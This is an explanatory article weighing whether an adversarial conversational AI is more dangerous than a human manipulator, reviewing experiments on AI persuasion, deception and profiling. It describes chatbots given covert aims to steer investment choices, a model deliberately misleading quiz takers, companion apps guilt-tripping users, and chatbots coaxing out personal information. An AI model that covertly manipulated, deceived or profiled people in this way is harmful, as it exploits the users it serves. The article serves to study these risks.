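# Why an adversarial AI interlocutor may be more dangerous than a human manipulator

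## What an adversarial AI interlocutor is, and what the comparison claims

An adversarial AI interlocutor is a conversational AI that works against the interests of the person it is talking to, regardless of who set its goal. Many writers on AI risk hold that such a system is more dangerous than a human manipulator because it can talk to millions of people at once, does not tire, remembers what each of them told it and has no reputation to lose. Sceptics reply that persuasion of any kind has only a small effect on people, and that AI has done little to change that.

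Suppose a fraudster spends his evenings persuading a retired teacher he met online to put her £40,000 savings into a fund he means to empty. Now suppose a chatbot promotes the same fund instead. Either will ask about her plans, answer her doubts and send her charts of past returns. The fraudster can manage perhaps a dozen such friendships, he has to sleep, and an earlier victim might recognise his name. The chatbot can hold thousands of these conversations in one night. But the fraudster can also phone her or visit her at home, and someone who would trust him might never trust a program.

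Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a harmless version of the chatbot in this story in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They told participants that they were testing an investment platform and asked them to divide a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one, both invented. A chatbot secretly instructed to favour one fund then talked with them for at least five exchanges, while a comparison group read cards that favoured the same fund. More of the people who talked to the chatbot switched to the fund it favoured, and more of them staked bonus money on their choice, than in the comparison group. No human persuader took part, so the study doesn't show how a fraudster would have done.

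### Where the aim comes from

The most ordinary source of a hostile aim is the business interest of the deployer, the person or organisation that puts an AI system into use and instructs it. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes a hypothetical user who asks a romantic companion chatbot what to have for dinner and is told to try a restaurant that paid for the mention. *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) reports that the companion app Replika used cruder methods. It made customers feel guilty so that they would keep talking, and it misled them about the program's ability to grow and learn.

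An aim can also come from a criminal or propagandist who uses a model to target people he has no other dealings with, as with a fraudster's chatbot or a covert influence operation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites press and company reports that some covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public.

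A system may also acquire an aim in training without anyone choosing it. Training rewards a system for some measurable result, and the system may come to pursue that result in ways its makers never intended. Burtell and Woodside give the example of recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts a person sees. Users with extreme tastes may be easier to predict, so a system rewarded for predicting clicks could score better by making its users more extreme. They add that it is unclear whether this happens in practice. Aims acquired in training are the least documented kind, and the usual threats, such as fining a company or arresting a fraudster, have no effect on an aim that no person holds.

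An AI that openly argues for a tax rise is trying to change the listener's mind, but that alone does not work against the listener's interests. An AI can still be adversarial when its purpose is open, as when a chatbot bearing a fund seller's logo recommends a ruinous fund. Errors do not make a system adversarial, because they can harm people without serving any aim. GPT-3, an early large language model, once answered a question about protecting the moon's environment by describing the moon's unique plants and animals. In 2022 Google's chatbot LaMDA convinced Blake Lemoine, an engineer at the company, that it was sentient, which Google had not intended.

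Barnes argues that when developers train a system on customers' approval, they tend to get one that tells people what they want to hear and reinforces their existing misconceptions. Such a system is harder to classify, because it is trained to win approval regardless of the person's interests, not to work against them. The distinction is less clear when revenue depends on users' attachment. The designers of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft, optimised it for the number of turns in a session, and an in-house study found an average of 23, compared with nine for text conversations between humans. Under the definition used here, a flattering system becomes adversarial once its deployer keeps up the flattery to retain people who would be better off leaving.

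### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. What counts as communication is vague. Burtell and Woodside give the example of the Thai government, which supports Thai restaurants abroad in the hope of improving foreigners' opinion of Thailand. The food may well do that, but few people would call serving it an argument. Their definition of AI persuasion also does not require intent, because a system can change beliefs that nobody set out to change.

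Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement instead of informing it. Philosophers often describe it as influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives an example that is hard for any short definition to handle. Irving makes Tonya feel guilty about something she is planning to do. That normally looks manipulative, but if her plan is seriously immoral, guilt may be what good judgement calls for. Jongepier and Klenk's *Online manipulation* sorts philosophical accounts by whether they locate manipulation in the process, the outcome or the breach of a norm. The same chapter uses the term "aggravating factor" for a feature that makes online manipulation more effective or its effects worse. An AI's scale, stamina and memory may all be aggravating factors.

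Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Borderline cases can involve only true statements. In one arm of the DeepMind experiment, the chatbot had a covert goal but was also instructed not to deceive or invent misinformation. A system can follow that instruction in every sentence, yet mention only the fund's good years and leave the listener believing that she has heard a neutral adviser. Whether this counts as deception depends on whether false beliefs about the speaker count, or only false beliefs about the fund.

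These distinctions matter because most experiments measure persuasion but do not show how much of it was manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues measured both, separating harm in the process (an attempt to subvert someone's reasoning) from harm in the outcome. When they told the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, 30.3 per cent of its replies on public policy contained at least one. When they gave it only the covert goal, 8.8 per cent did. Yet in the policy conversations, the model changed no more minds when told to use the cues, and appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief. The correlation does not show that the appeals backfired, but it is a reason not to infer a system's effect from how manipulative its language looks.

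### How experiments measure persuasion

In the attitude studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, people rated their agreement with a British policy stance on three scales from 0 to 100, held a text conversation, and then rated the stance again. A random share of them had a control conversation instead, a chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. The persuasive effect is the gap between the groups afterwards, in percentage points, with a statistical adjustment for the issue and for where each person began:

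persuasive effect = average agreement after persuasion − average agreement after a control conversation

In an invented example, both groups start at 40, and the first ends at 52 and the second at 42. The effect is 10 points, not 12. The control conversation accounts for the way answers can drift when people face the same question twice.

An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that one person in ten moved from one end of the scale to the other and the rest didn't move. A political campaign might be happy with either, but the second is worth far more to a fraudster, who needs somebody to hand over their savings.

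The DeepMind team instead report odds ratios, which divide the odds that someone crossed the midpoint of the scale after talking to the chatbot by the same odds after reading the cards. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and readers can't convert the ratio into points without the underlying ratings. Both teams also tracked whether participants donated, staked or kept small bonuses. Barnes points out that what people say they believe just after a conversation may differ from what they believe, and that some professed beliefs mainly signal membership of a group. Tracking the bonuses partly addresses this problem, though a £1 bonus is far smaller than £40,000.

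### Dangerous in what sense, and next to whom

"More dangerous" has at least four meanings in this debate, and evidence for one may say little about another.

The narrowest claim is about danger per conversation, that an hour with a chatbot is more likely to cost someone their savings than an hour with a human fraudster. A claim about danger per perpetrator instead compares a fraudster who has a chatbot with the same fraudster without one. The chatbot could be less persuasive than its owner and still ruin more people, because it talks to more of them.

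Danger across society concerns the total effect, which must account for the human manipulation that AI replaces, the defences that people build and the AI systems that argue for the other side. Much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, as Hackenburg and colleagues observe, so the effect on society depends on what AI persuasion displaces. Worst-case danger concerns rare and extreme outcomes. Barnes describes ideologies that pass from parent to child almost unchanged, communities so isolated that they can no longer cooperate, and authoritarian rule that never loosens. An experiment that measures average shifts in attitude provides little evidence for or against the possibility of such outcomes.

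The phrase "a human manipulator" is just as loose. It can mean a layperson, an expert or a trusted intimate, and the teacher's fraudster is an expert trying to become an intimate. Laypeople are the easiest to recruit for a comparison, and are typically online workers paid by the hour. Experts are a more demanding benchmark. Hackenburg's team used champion debaters, and professional canvassers who had held a median of some 10,000 conversations. Barnes uses an intimate as the benchmark, defining moderately competent AI persuasion as matching the influence of a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner, who has years of acquaintance to draw on. All of Hackenburg's persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and the team warn that an AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people whom the audience knows and trusts.

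The remaining benchmark is an organisation, such as a call centre that sells worthless shares or a state's propaganda office. Barnes cites an estimate that Chinese party workers write about 500 million social media posts, roughly one in two hundred. An organisation of this kind works in shifts, keeps files on its targets and drops the scripts that fail. An AI's stamina, memory and reach look much less special by comparison, and the main remaining differences are that the AI is cheaper and needs fewer accomplices. Many arguments that AI is more dangerous rest on an unstated comparison between many AI systems and a single person.

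### The argument, premise by premise

No single author states the whole argument in the form below, but each step has defenders.

1. One system can converse with far more people than one human manipulator can, and each extra conversation costs little.
2. It can come back to the same person as often, and stay as long, as the person allows.
3. In a single conversation it persuades at least as well as a human would.
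4. What it learns about the person, then and earlier, makes it more persuasive still.
5. The changes it brings about last at least as long as those a human brings about, or it can renew them before they fade.
6. Point for point, those changes do at least as much harm.
7. Fear for their good name keeps many people from manipulating others. It has no hold on the system, and a weaker one on a deployer who can stay out of sight.
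8. People and institutions do not adapt quickly enough to cancel these advantages.

From these it is supposed to follow that an adversarial AI interlocutor does more harm than a human manipulator would in its place. The first six premises concern the terms of a product:

harm = people reached × conversations each × effect per conversation × share that lasts × harm per unit of change

"People reached" means people who enter into conversation. Unread messages don't count, so exposure (whether a message gets to a person who attends to it) needs to be treated separately from persuasive skill. "Effect per conversation" is measured in points on the 0–100 scale, and "harm per unit of change" is the damage done by each point that lasts, such as lost savings.

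Because the terms multiply, a large advantage in one can outweigh a disadvantage in another. Someone who rejects premise 3 can therefore still hold that AI is more dangerous per perpetrator, if its advantage in numbers is large enough. The product is a simplification, since it counts a tenth conversation as much as a first, though people may well have stopped listening by then. It also multiplies averages, which gives the right total only if the terms are uncorrelated. If the people who are easiest to reach are also the hardest to influence, the product overstates the harm.

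| Claimed advantage | Term it would raise |
|---|---|
| Many conversations at once | People reached |
| Low cost per conversation | People reached; conversations each |
| No fatigue | Conversations each |
| High throughput (text produced in a given time), and a choice among many draft replies | Effect per conversation |
| Profiling and personalisation | Effect per conversation; also harm per unit of change, if the profile reveals who has most to lose |
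| Persistent memory | Effect per conversation, from the second one on; share that lasts, through well-timed reminders |
| No reputational cost | None directly |

Reputational loss, which is what a speaker loses in future dealings when others catch him lying or manipulating, is not part of the product because it acts earlier, on whether he is willing to manipulate at all. A financial adviser with a local practice may have the skill to cheat the teacher but never try, and then the harm is zero whatever the other terms are. Removing this restraint leads to new attempts but doesn't necessarily make any single attempt more effective. How many it adds depends on who set the aim. A bank that deploys a chatbot still has a reputation to protect, whereas an anonymous fraudster had little to lose even before using one.

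### How the argument took shape

Drawing heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas, Barnes argued in 2021 that an AI companion or assistant that spent hours a week with its user could have a large influence without superhuman skill. She acknowledged that people seem hard to persuade. Evolution should have left them hard to manipulate in short encounters with those they have no reason to trust. Canvassing and propaganda seemed to have small effects, and only about 5 per cent of Americans had switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. But she argued that persuaders have always been short of personalised time, which a spouse has plenty of and a campaign almost entirely lacks.

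She added that persuasion is easy to train for because a developer can ask people afterwards what they think. She calculated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute chats at $20 an hour. She gave a 30 per cent chance that a companion of this kind would be feasible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, and called such numbers "very made-up". She also thought the whole threat was perhaps ten times smaller than that of more standard alignment failures, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend.

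Burtell and Woodside listed the strengths and weaknesses of AI as a persuader. An AI can draft many replies and send the one most likely to persuade. It does not tire, costs less than a person, can draw on its conversations with other people, and can play a role, such as a therapist, that leads people to trust it more than they should. But it has no body language and no first-hand experience, such as having eaten at a restaurant it reviews. Many people also distrust new technology, and nobody knew whether people conform to a machine's opinion in private as they do to the opinions of those around them. The list includes the lack of "reputational concerns", but Burtell and Woodside illustrate it with an AI's stamina in dealing with tiresome people. The claim that lying harms a person's later dealings, but might not harm an AI's, needs a separate argument.

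*The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023) describes conversational manipulation as a feedback loop in which the system exerts some influence, senses the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats. A thermostat controls heat in the same way, with a target temperature in place of the objective that a corporate sponsor or a state sets for the conversational agent. In a shorter article for CEPA, a policy institute, Rosenberg added that a system with stored conversations could build "persuasion profiles", which record whether facts, emotional appeals or playing on insecurities works best on each user. The system could then use what it senses in one conversation to influence the user in the next.

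Rosenberg considered the objection that salespeople have always read their customers and adjusted. He answered that AI would read them better, by detecting facial expressions too brief for a human to notice, changes in facial blood flow and widening pupils, and he asked regulators to bar platforms from tracking such reactions to persuade people. He was forecasting what systems with cameras and microphones would do, and he offered no experiment in which such a system persuaded anyone. AI using only text has since outperformed expert persuaders.

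## How an AI compares with skilled people in a single conversation

The argument's third premise is that an AI persuades at least as well as a human in a single conversation. Most experiments up to 2025 found little difference between the two. Later experiments compared newer models with far more skilled people, and the AI was more persuasive in text chat, apparently because it can write much more in the time people are willing to spend.

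### Experiments up to 2025

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared the persuasiveness of text by large language models with that of text by people. It combined results from different scales using Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical answer lies from the average), with a correction for small samples. The pooled g was 0.02 in the AI's favour, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, a g of 0.02 would be half a point.

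The studies disagreed more than that average suggests. Chance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation among their 12 estimates, so the AI probably did better in some settings than in others. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the differences could be explained by the model, the topic, or whether participants chatted with the persuader or read a single message. None of these made a significant difference on its own. When they combined all three in one analysis, the AI did much better in chats than with single messages, but that analysis estimates five effects from only 12 data points. It also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 persuaded better than GPT-4, which is hard to believe, and they warn that it may be fitting noise.

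Seven of the 12 estimates came from single messages, most of them written by models of the GPT-3 generation. The human messages were often weak too. Hackenburg and Ibrahim of the Oxford Internet Institute pointed out that earlier research that found parity on political issues had taken its human messages from non-experts on crowdsourcing platforms, whose writing can be poor. The finding of parity is therefore weak evidence of how a current model would do against a skilled person, because testing old models understates AI's current ability, while comparing them with weak human writers overstates it.

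### A quiz with paid persuaders

One of the seven studies paid its human persuaders for succeeding. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), which other papers cite under Philipp Schoenegger's name, recruited 1,242 people online. Most of them took a ten-question quiz of trivia, illusions and forecasts, with two possible answers to each question, and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone. The rest chatted during each question with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. For each question, the study randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money whenever the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the advice might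 not be helpful.

When the persuader argued for the right answer, quiz takers followed Claude 88.6 per cent of the time and humans 85.1 per cent. When the persuader argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude 45.7 per cent of the time and humans 35.4 per cent. People who took the quiz alone answered 70.2 per cent of the questions correctly. Deceptive humans lowered that to 62.4 per cent and a deceptive Claude to 55.1 per cent, so Claude's deception reduced accuracy by about twice as much.

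The quiz is closer to the adversarial case than most persuasion experiments, because the person and the machine were both trying to mislead someone. But DeepSeek v3, the model tested in a follow-up, did not fully match Claude's advantage. It did about as well as the human persuaders overall and significantly better only when it was arguing for wrong answers. This result is weaker than the one for Claude, because Liu and colleagues recruited no new human persuaders for the follow-up and compared DeepSeek with those from the original experiment.

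Claude's lead over the human persuaders also began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each further question, while the humans held steady. The decline occurred only on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80 per cent confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude's advice 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. This analysis by Liu and colleagues was exploratory, and sceptical people may have been more likely to have that experience. Still, an AI that lies repeatedly to the same person within one conversation seems to lose much of its lead.

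Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude persuaded by sounding certain. It used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often than the human persuaders did, and quiz takers were more likely to go along with persuaders who used them. In a statistical model that divided Claude's lead among five features of its language, these words accounted for about 1.4 points, the only share reliably different from zero. The estimate for word count was larger, at 4.8 points, but too imprecise to rule out no effect. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders. DeepSeek used words of certainty even more often than Claude but persuaded less, so sounding certain can't be the whole explanation.

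### An AI in formal debates

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) used better human opponents. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took part in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced debaters. Five raters judged each debate without knowing which side was the AI. They gave Llama the win 51.2 per cent of the time, and it ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average performance. Raters scored it above the humans for clarity, confidence and formality, and level with them on most matters of substance, such as evidence and originality.

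This was a considerable advance on 2019, when IBM's purpose-built Project Debater lost an exhibition debate on preschool subsidies to Harish Natarajan, a former world finalist, even though most of the audience said they had learned more from the machine. But a debate tests something different from a persuasive conversation. The raters were reading an argument between two other parties, whereas a fraudster's target takes part in the conversation and can raise the doubts that matter to her. Still, the raters' own opinions tended to move towards the side they had picked as the winner, whether Llama or a human.

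### Tournament winners, champion debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues then ran a much larger comparison, published in June 2026 and later revised and retitled. The team preregistered all four experiments, filing the plans publicly before collecting data. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. Three of the experiments measured attitudes to ten British policy proposals, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age and banning social media for under-16s. Conversations in those three had a median of six turns and lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

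The human persuaders came from four groups. Random laypeople were online workers chosen to represent the British population. Selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 such workers who competed in a four-round persuasion tournament over three weeks. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and included four world champions and 11 continental champions. They also voted on which proposals everyone would argue about, choosing the ones they expected to argue best. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm.

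| Persuaders | Number | Pay and prizes | Preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour; £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 an hour; top prizes of £250 to £1,000; about £8 a conversation | 4 days' notice; 3 hours' practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour; the same top prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
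| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour; the same top prizes; about £8.50 a conversation | 21 days' notice; 8 hours of paid research; 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The last two columns are in percentage points. For each conversation, persuaders earned £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, so someone half as persuasive as the AI would earn £7.50. The AI side was six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to persuade by giving information because earlier work had found that strategy the most effective. Together they moved attitudes by about 12.9 points.

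Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the group averages hid a few people who rival the AI. They estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 laypeople and debaters, and the highest was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average in the same experiments. They adjusted each estimate towards the average of the persuader's group so that luck wouldn't be mistaken for skill. Without that adjustment, three of 318 estimates (each coached debater has two) were higher than the AI's by a statistically significant margin, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if everyone were as persuasive as the AI.

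The AI led on all ten proposals, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its lead was largest among people who initially opposed the proposal, perhaps partly because supporters had little room left to move. It was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. Human fatigue did not appear to contribute to the lead. Many of the human persuaders held several conversations back to back during each day's four-hour session, yet they were as effective in later conversations as in earlier ones.

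In *Import AI 462*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the results "definitive" and named two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, as the strongest persuaders. "Definitive" is fair for text chats between strangers about public policy, because the AI's lead holds across issues, opponents and most kinds of participant. Whether it holds in other settings depends on what causes it.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

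If the AI used tricks that the humans did not know, the humans might learn them. Hackenburg and colleagues invited the elite debaters back, and 43 came. In two four-hour sessions, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also review the transcripts of their earlier conversations, see how far each one had shifted the other person's view, and see what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

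After this coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19 per cent longer and made 54 per cent more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so it may not have risen at all. The gap between them and the AI in the same experiment narrowed from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. (The 4.6 in the table comes from an analysis that pools three experiments.) The coaching lasted only eight hours, but the debaters averaged nearly nine years of competitive debating and had a strong financial reason to improve.

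The team then handicapped the machine. In the original experiment, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The constrained version had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep its messages to an average of about 51 words. Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the team reset the target each day according to how far the AI had strayed:

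next target = (debaters' average − share of sample collected × AI's average so far) ÷ (1 − share of sample collected)

Suppose the AI had averaged 60 words halfway through the experiment. The next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5, or 42 words, to bring the overall average back to 51 by the end.

With limits on its length and speed, the AI tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The unconstrained AI beat the limited version by 4.2 points, almost exactly its lead over the coached debaters. Participants were randomly assigned to one version or the other, so this comparison is good evidence that the limits caused the drop. The team imposed both limits at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

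Throughput is therefore an advantage in its own right. If an AI can put five times as many words in front of someone before she loses patience, it does not need to understand people better than a champion debater does, or judge better what to say next. Premise 3 does not depend on this advantage, since even the slowed AI matched the best-prepared humans in the study.

The experiment's design caused some of the human slowness. The team disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who can paste in prepared answers would be faster. A fraudster working from a script in a call centre can do that, and he may spread his case over weeks of messages instead of 14 minutes. The AI's advantage should also shrink in speech, because people talk several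 times faster than the debaters typed, and an AI would need about two minutes to read out one of its 294-word replies at an ordinary speaking pace.

### Whether facts did the work

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that more words persuade better because they carry more facts. They used an automated system to extract every checkable claim from the conversations and test it by web search. They then measured claim density, the number of such claims per conversation, which was about 37 for the unconstrained AI and about 12 for the slowed version.

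Participants' ratings of their partners fit this account. Slowing the AI lowered by nearly 12 points each their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned. Ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by only six or seven points, and the slowed AI seemed more human. If warmth or rapport had been the main source of the AI's lead, one would expect the ratings of understanding and enjoyment to have fallen the most.

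In the June version of the paper, claim density also accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasive effect from one group of persuaders or model to another. The relationship is logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 increases persuasion about as much as going from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, the team no longer found a clear difference between AI and human persuaders.

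A close fit across 13 conditions doesn't prove that facts persuaded people. Each condition is an average over many conversations, and the conditions differ in much besides the number of claims. Those with the most claims also had the longest messages and came from fluent models that may have sounded more certain. Liu and colleagues favour sounding certain as the explanation for their quiz results. With only 13 points, any feature that separates AI from laypeople, and strong models from weak ones, would fit fairly well. Nobody randomly assigned persuaders to use more facts while holding length and style fixed.

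The theory does not easily explain why the slowed AI and the coached debaters tied. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a rise of 54 per cent, so the debaters must have ended up making between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 and persuaded no better. On a logarithmic scale, the step from under five claims to 12 is nearly as large as the step from 12 to 37, which was accompanied by a difference of 4.2 points. Each of the debaters' claims may have been more persuasive, or something else about their messages may have made up the difference. The automated system may also have missed claims that the debaters made in passing.

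Other experiments provide more direct evidence that facts matter. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports on two sets of studies in which chatbots argued for political candidates and positions. Bots told not to use facts were far less persuasive. This result comes from changing the bots' instructions, not from comparing different persuaders. However, it doesn't show how much of the AI's lead over people comes from facts, because a bot that can't cite evidence is also likely to write vaguer and weaker arguments.

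The number of claims predicted persuasion less well when Hackenburg and colleagues counted only the accurate ones. If participants had been weighing evidence and discarding what was false, we would expect the accurate claims to predict it better. This suggests that false claims also helped to persuade, though the two counts rise and fall together and 13 conditions are too few to separate them cleanly. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. If false claims do persuade, that helps an adversarial AI, because someone reading 37 claims in a quarter of an hour can't check many of them, and the system can invent a claim at least as quickly as it can find a true one.

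### Asking for money

Changing someone's opinion about the pension age is very different from getting them to give money. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI's effects on attitudes did not correlate with its effects on behaviour, and in which information-dense conversations were less effective at moving people to political action. They therefore measured donations in their fourth experiment. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and compared them with Claude Opus 4.6. After a conversation with a canvasser or Claude, or a control conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers told Claude to explain in concrete terms what a single donation achieves.

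According to the June version of the paper, people who had talked to Claude gave 17.2 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more. The paper's summary describes Claude as nearly three times as effective. The 10.8 pence gap is well established, with a confidence interval from 6.4 to 15.1, but the ratio is less certain. The interval for the canvassers runs from zero to 12.8 pence, and dividing by a number that may be close to zero can produce a very wide range of ratios. Claude persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave donated larger amounts.

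Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers, and above them on everything the team thought might encourage giving. This included emotional appeal and getting people to plan how they would donate, although Claude's instructions mentioned only the effects of a donation. The ratings may partly reflect a general liking for whoever had just persuaded them, but they are still evidence against the idea that people feel nothing when a machine asks them for help.

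The experiment did not let canvassers make their appeal in person, as they normally do, where a stranger may find it awkward to refuse. The sum was also small and came from a bonus participants had just received, whereas someone about to move her savings has far more reason to check with another person first.

### What remains after months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone back for a follow-up survey, about ten months after most of the attitude conversations and about five months after those with the canvassers. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. About 15 per cent of the AI's effect therefore remained, compared with about 5 per cent of the humans'. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, and by then neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

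These figures are lower than earlier ones, which covered a shorter period. David Rand, a senior author on the studies that Vanguard covered, said that about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and about a third in the United States. A steady decline could explain both sets of results, but they should not be treated as a single trend because the issues, models and participants differed. The later survey was also not preregistered, and the people who answered it may differ from those who did not.

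The follow-up is consistent with the first half of premise 5, that the changes an AI produces last at least as long as those a human produces. But so little of either effect remained that it would be rash to say AI persuasion is three times as durable. The decline matters a great deal to a campaign that wants to change how people vote next year, since a single conversation seems unlikely to achieve much unless others follow. It matters less to a fraudster. If the teacher transfers her savings on the evening of the conversation, he doesn't need her to still be persuaded by spring.

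### Text, strangers and open argument

All of these comparisons took place in writing, where an AI's speed helps it most and people can't use their voice, face or physical presence. Hackenburg and colleagues note that humans may do better in person. They also cite large studies that found only a small benefit from using video instead of text for political messages, and none from adding attentive listening to a video conversation, so the human advantage may be smaller than one would expect. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes typical professionals from the best humans at their own craft, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation. Champion debaters are a hard test for an AI, but in these comparisons they were typing to strangers, which isn't the medium in which they became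 champions.

The participants were volunteers paid about £12 an hour to hold a conversation and answer questions about it, so they had a reason to keep reading a 294-word reply, unlike someone approached out of the blue. Linch argues that AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals outside the laboratory, and whether survey effects carry over to ordinary life is also disputed. The persuaders were all strangers to the participants and knew little about them. Only one study in the meta-analysis tested personalisation, by giving the AI details about the other person, though more experiments have tested it since.

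The AI also argued openly, giving reasons for its position on a public issue, and participants knew which way it was trying to persuade them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes this kind of persuasion, which offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation. Some of the 37 claims were false, so the distinction is not perfectly clean. But the debaters had no occasion to feign friendship, exploit loneliness or threaten anyone, skills that a practised manipulator may have and a champion debater may lack. Google DeepMind's investment experiment gave a chatbot a hidden aim but did not compare it with a human. In the quiz run by Liu and colleagues, both the AI and the humans it was compared with tried to deceive, and the AI did better, but a quiz taker who believed it lost only the small reward for a correct answer.

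## Whether knowing the person makes an AI more persuasive

The argument's fourth premise is that an AI becomes more persuasive once it knows something about the person. Models given someone's age, politics or personality were usually only slightly more persuasive than the same models without that information. But the profiles contained little detail, and most of the experiments were about political opinions or small donations. None of the experiments below tested whether an AI with a detailed profile of someone could exploit a weakness of theirs when told to.

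### Four kinds of profiling

Researchers use "profiling" and "microtargeting" for several different practices. The simplest is to give the AI demographic facts about the person. The fraudster could buy a marketing list with the retired teacher's age, sex, former job and town, and put those details in his chatbot's instructions.

Personality scores come from questionnaires, most of which measure the "Big Five" traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). If the teacher scored high on neuroticism, the chatbot could stress how safe the fund is. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* explains that, in theory, this works because a message that fits someone's traits seems more relevant to them.

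A system can also infer facts and traits from what a person has written, without asking. It can adjust during the conversation too, by answering a doubt the person has just raised or dropping an argument they ignored. Rosenberg's feedback loop describes this live adjustment. Any chatbot that reads a person's replies does some of it, including the "non-personalised" chatbots in these experiments. Most of the experiments therefore measure only what a profile adds to live adjustment.

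### What a model can infer from someone's writing

A model can infer facts about a person by combining clues from their texts. For example, a prompt in *GraphProfiler* (2026) gives the model a small set of texts by one person and the name of one attribute, such as age or income. Clues to age include the person's career stage, the ages of their children or a mention of retirement. The model returns an answer, a confidence score from 1 to 5 and a short reason, or "Unknown" if the texts don't support an answer.

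Suppose the teacher has written on a gardening forum that she taught for 35 years, that her pension lump sum is still in the bank, and that the house is very quiet now. A model could conclude that she is in her sixties, has savings and may live alone, though she never put those facts together herself.

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested whether language models could infer attributes such as location, income and sex from real Reddit profiles. The models' first guess was right up to 85 per cent of the time, and one of their top three guesses was right up to 95 per cent of the time. They did this at about a hundredth of the cost of human profilers and in 1/240 of the time. A human fraudster could draw many of the same conclusions from the teacher's posts, but he wouldn't have the time or money to do it for everyone on the forum.

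Personality is much harder to infer. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and Li, 2025) compared models' predictions with people's measured traits. Every correlation was below 0.26, so the predictions accounted for less than 7 per cent of the differences between people. Prompting the models to reason step by step barely helped. Newer models may do better, but people mention their jobs and towns far more often than they describe how anxious they are.

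A chatbot can ask people about themselves instead of waiting for clues. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) points out that a model can follow up on an ambiguous answer, which a fixed questionnaire can't do. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots that used various strategies to encourage disclosure. The larger models seemed to extract more personal information without much change in what people thought of them.

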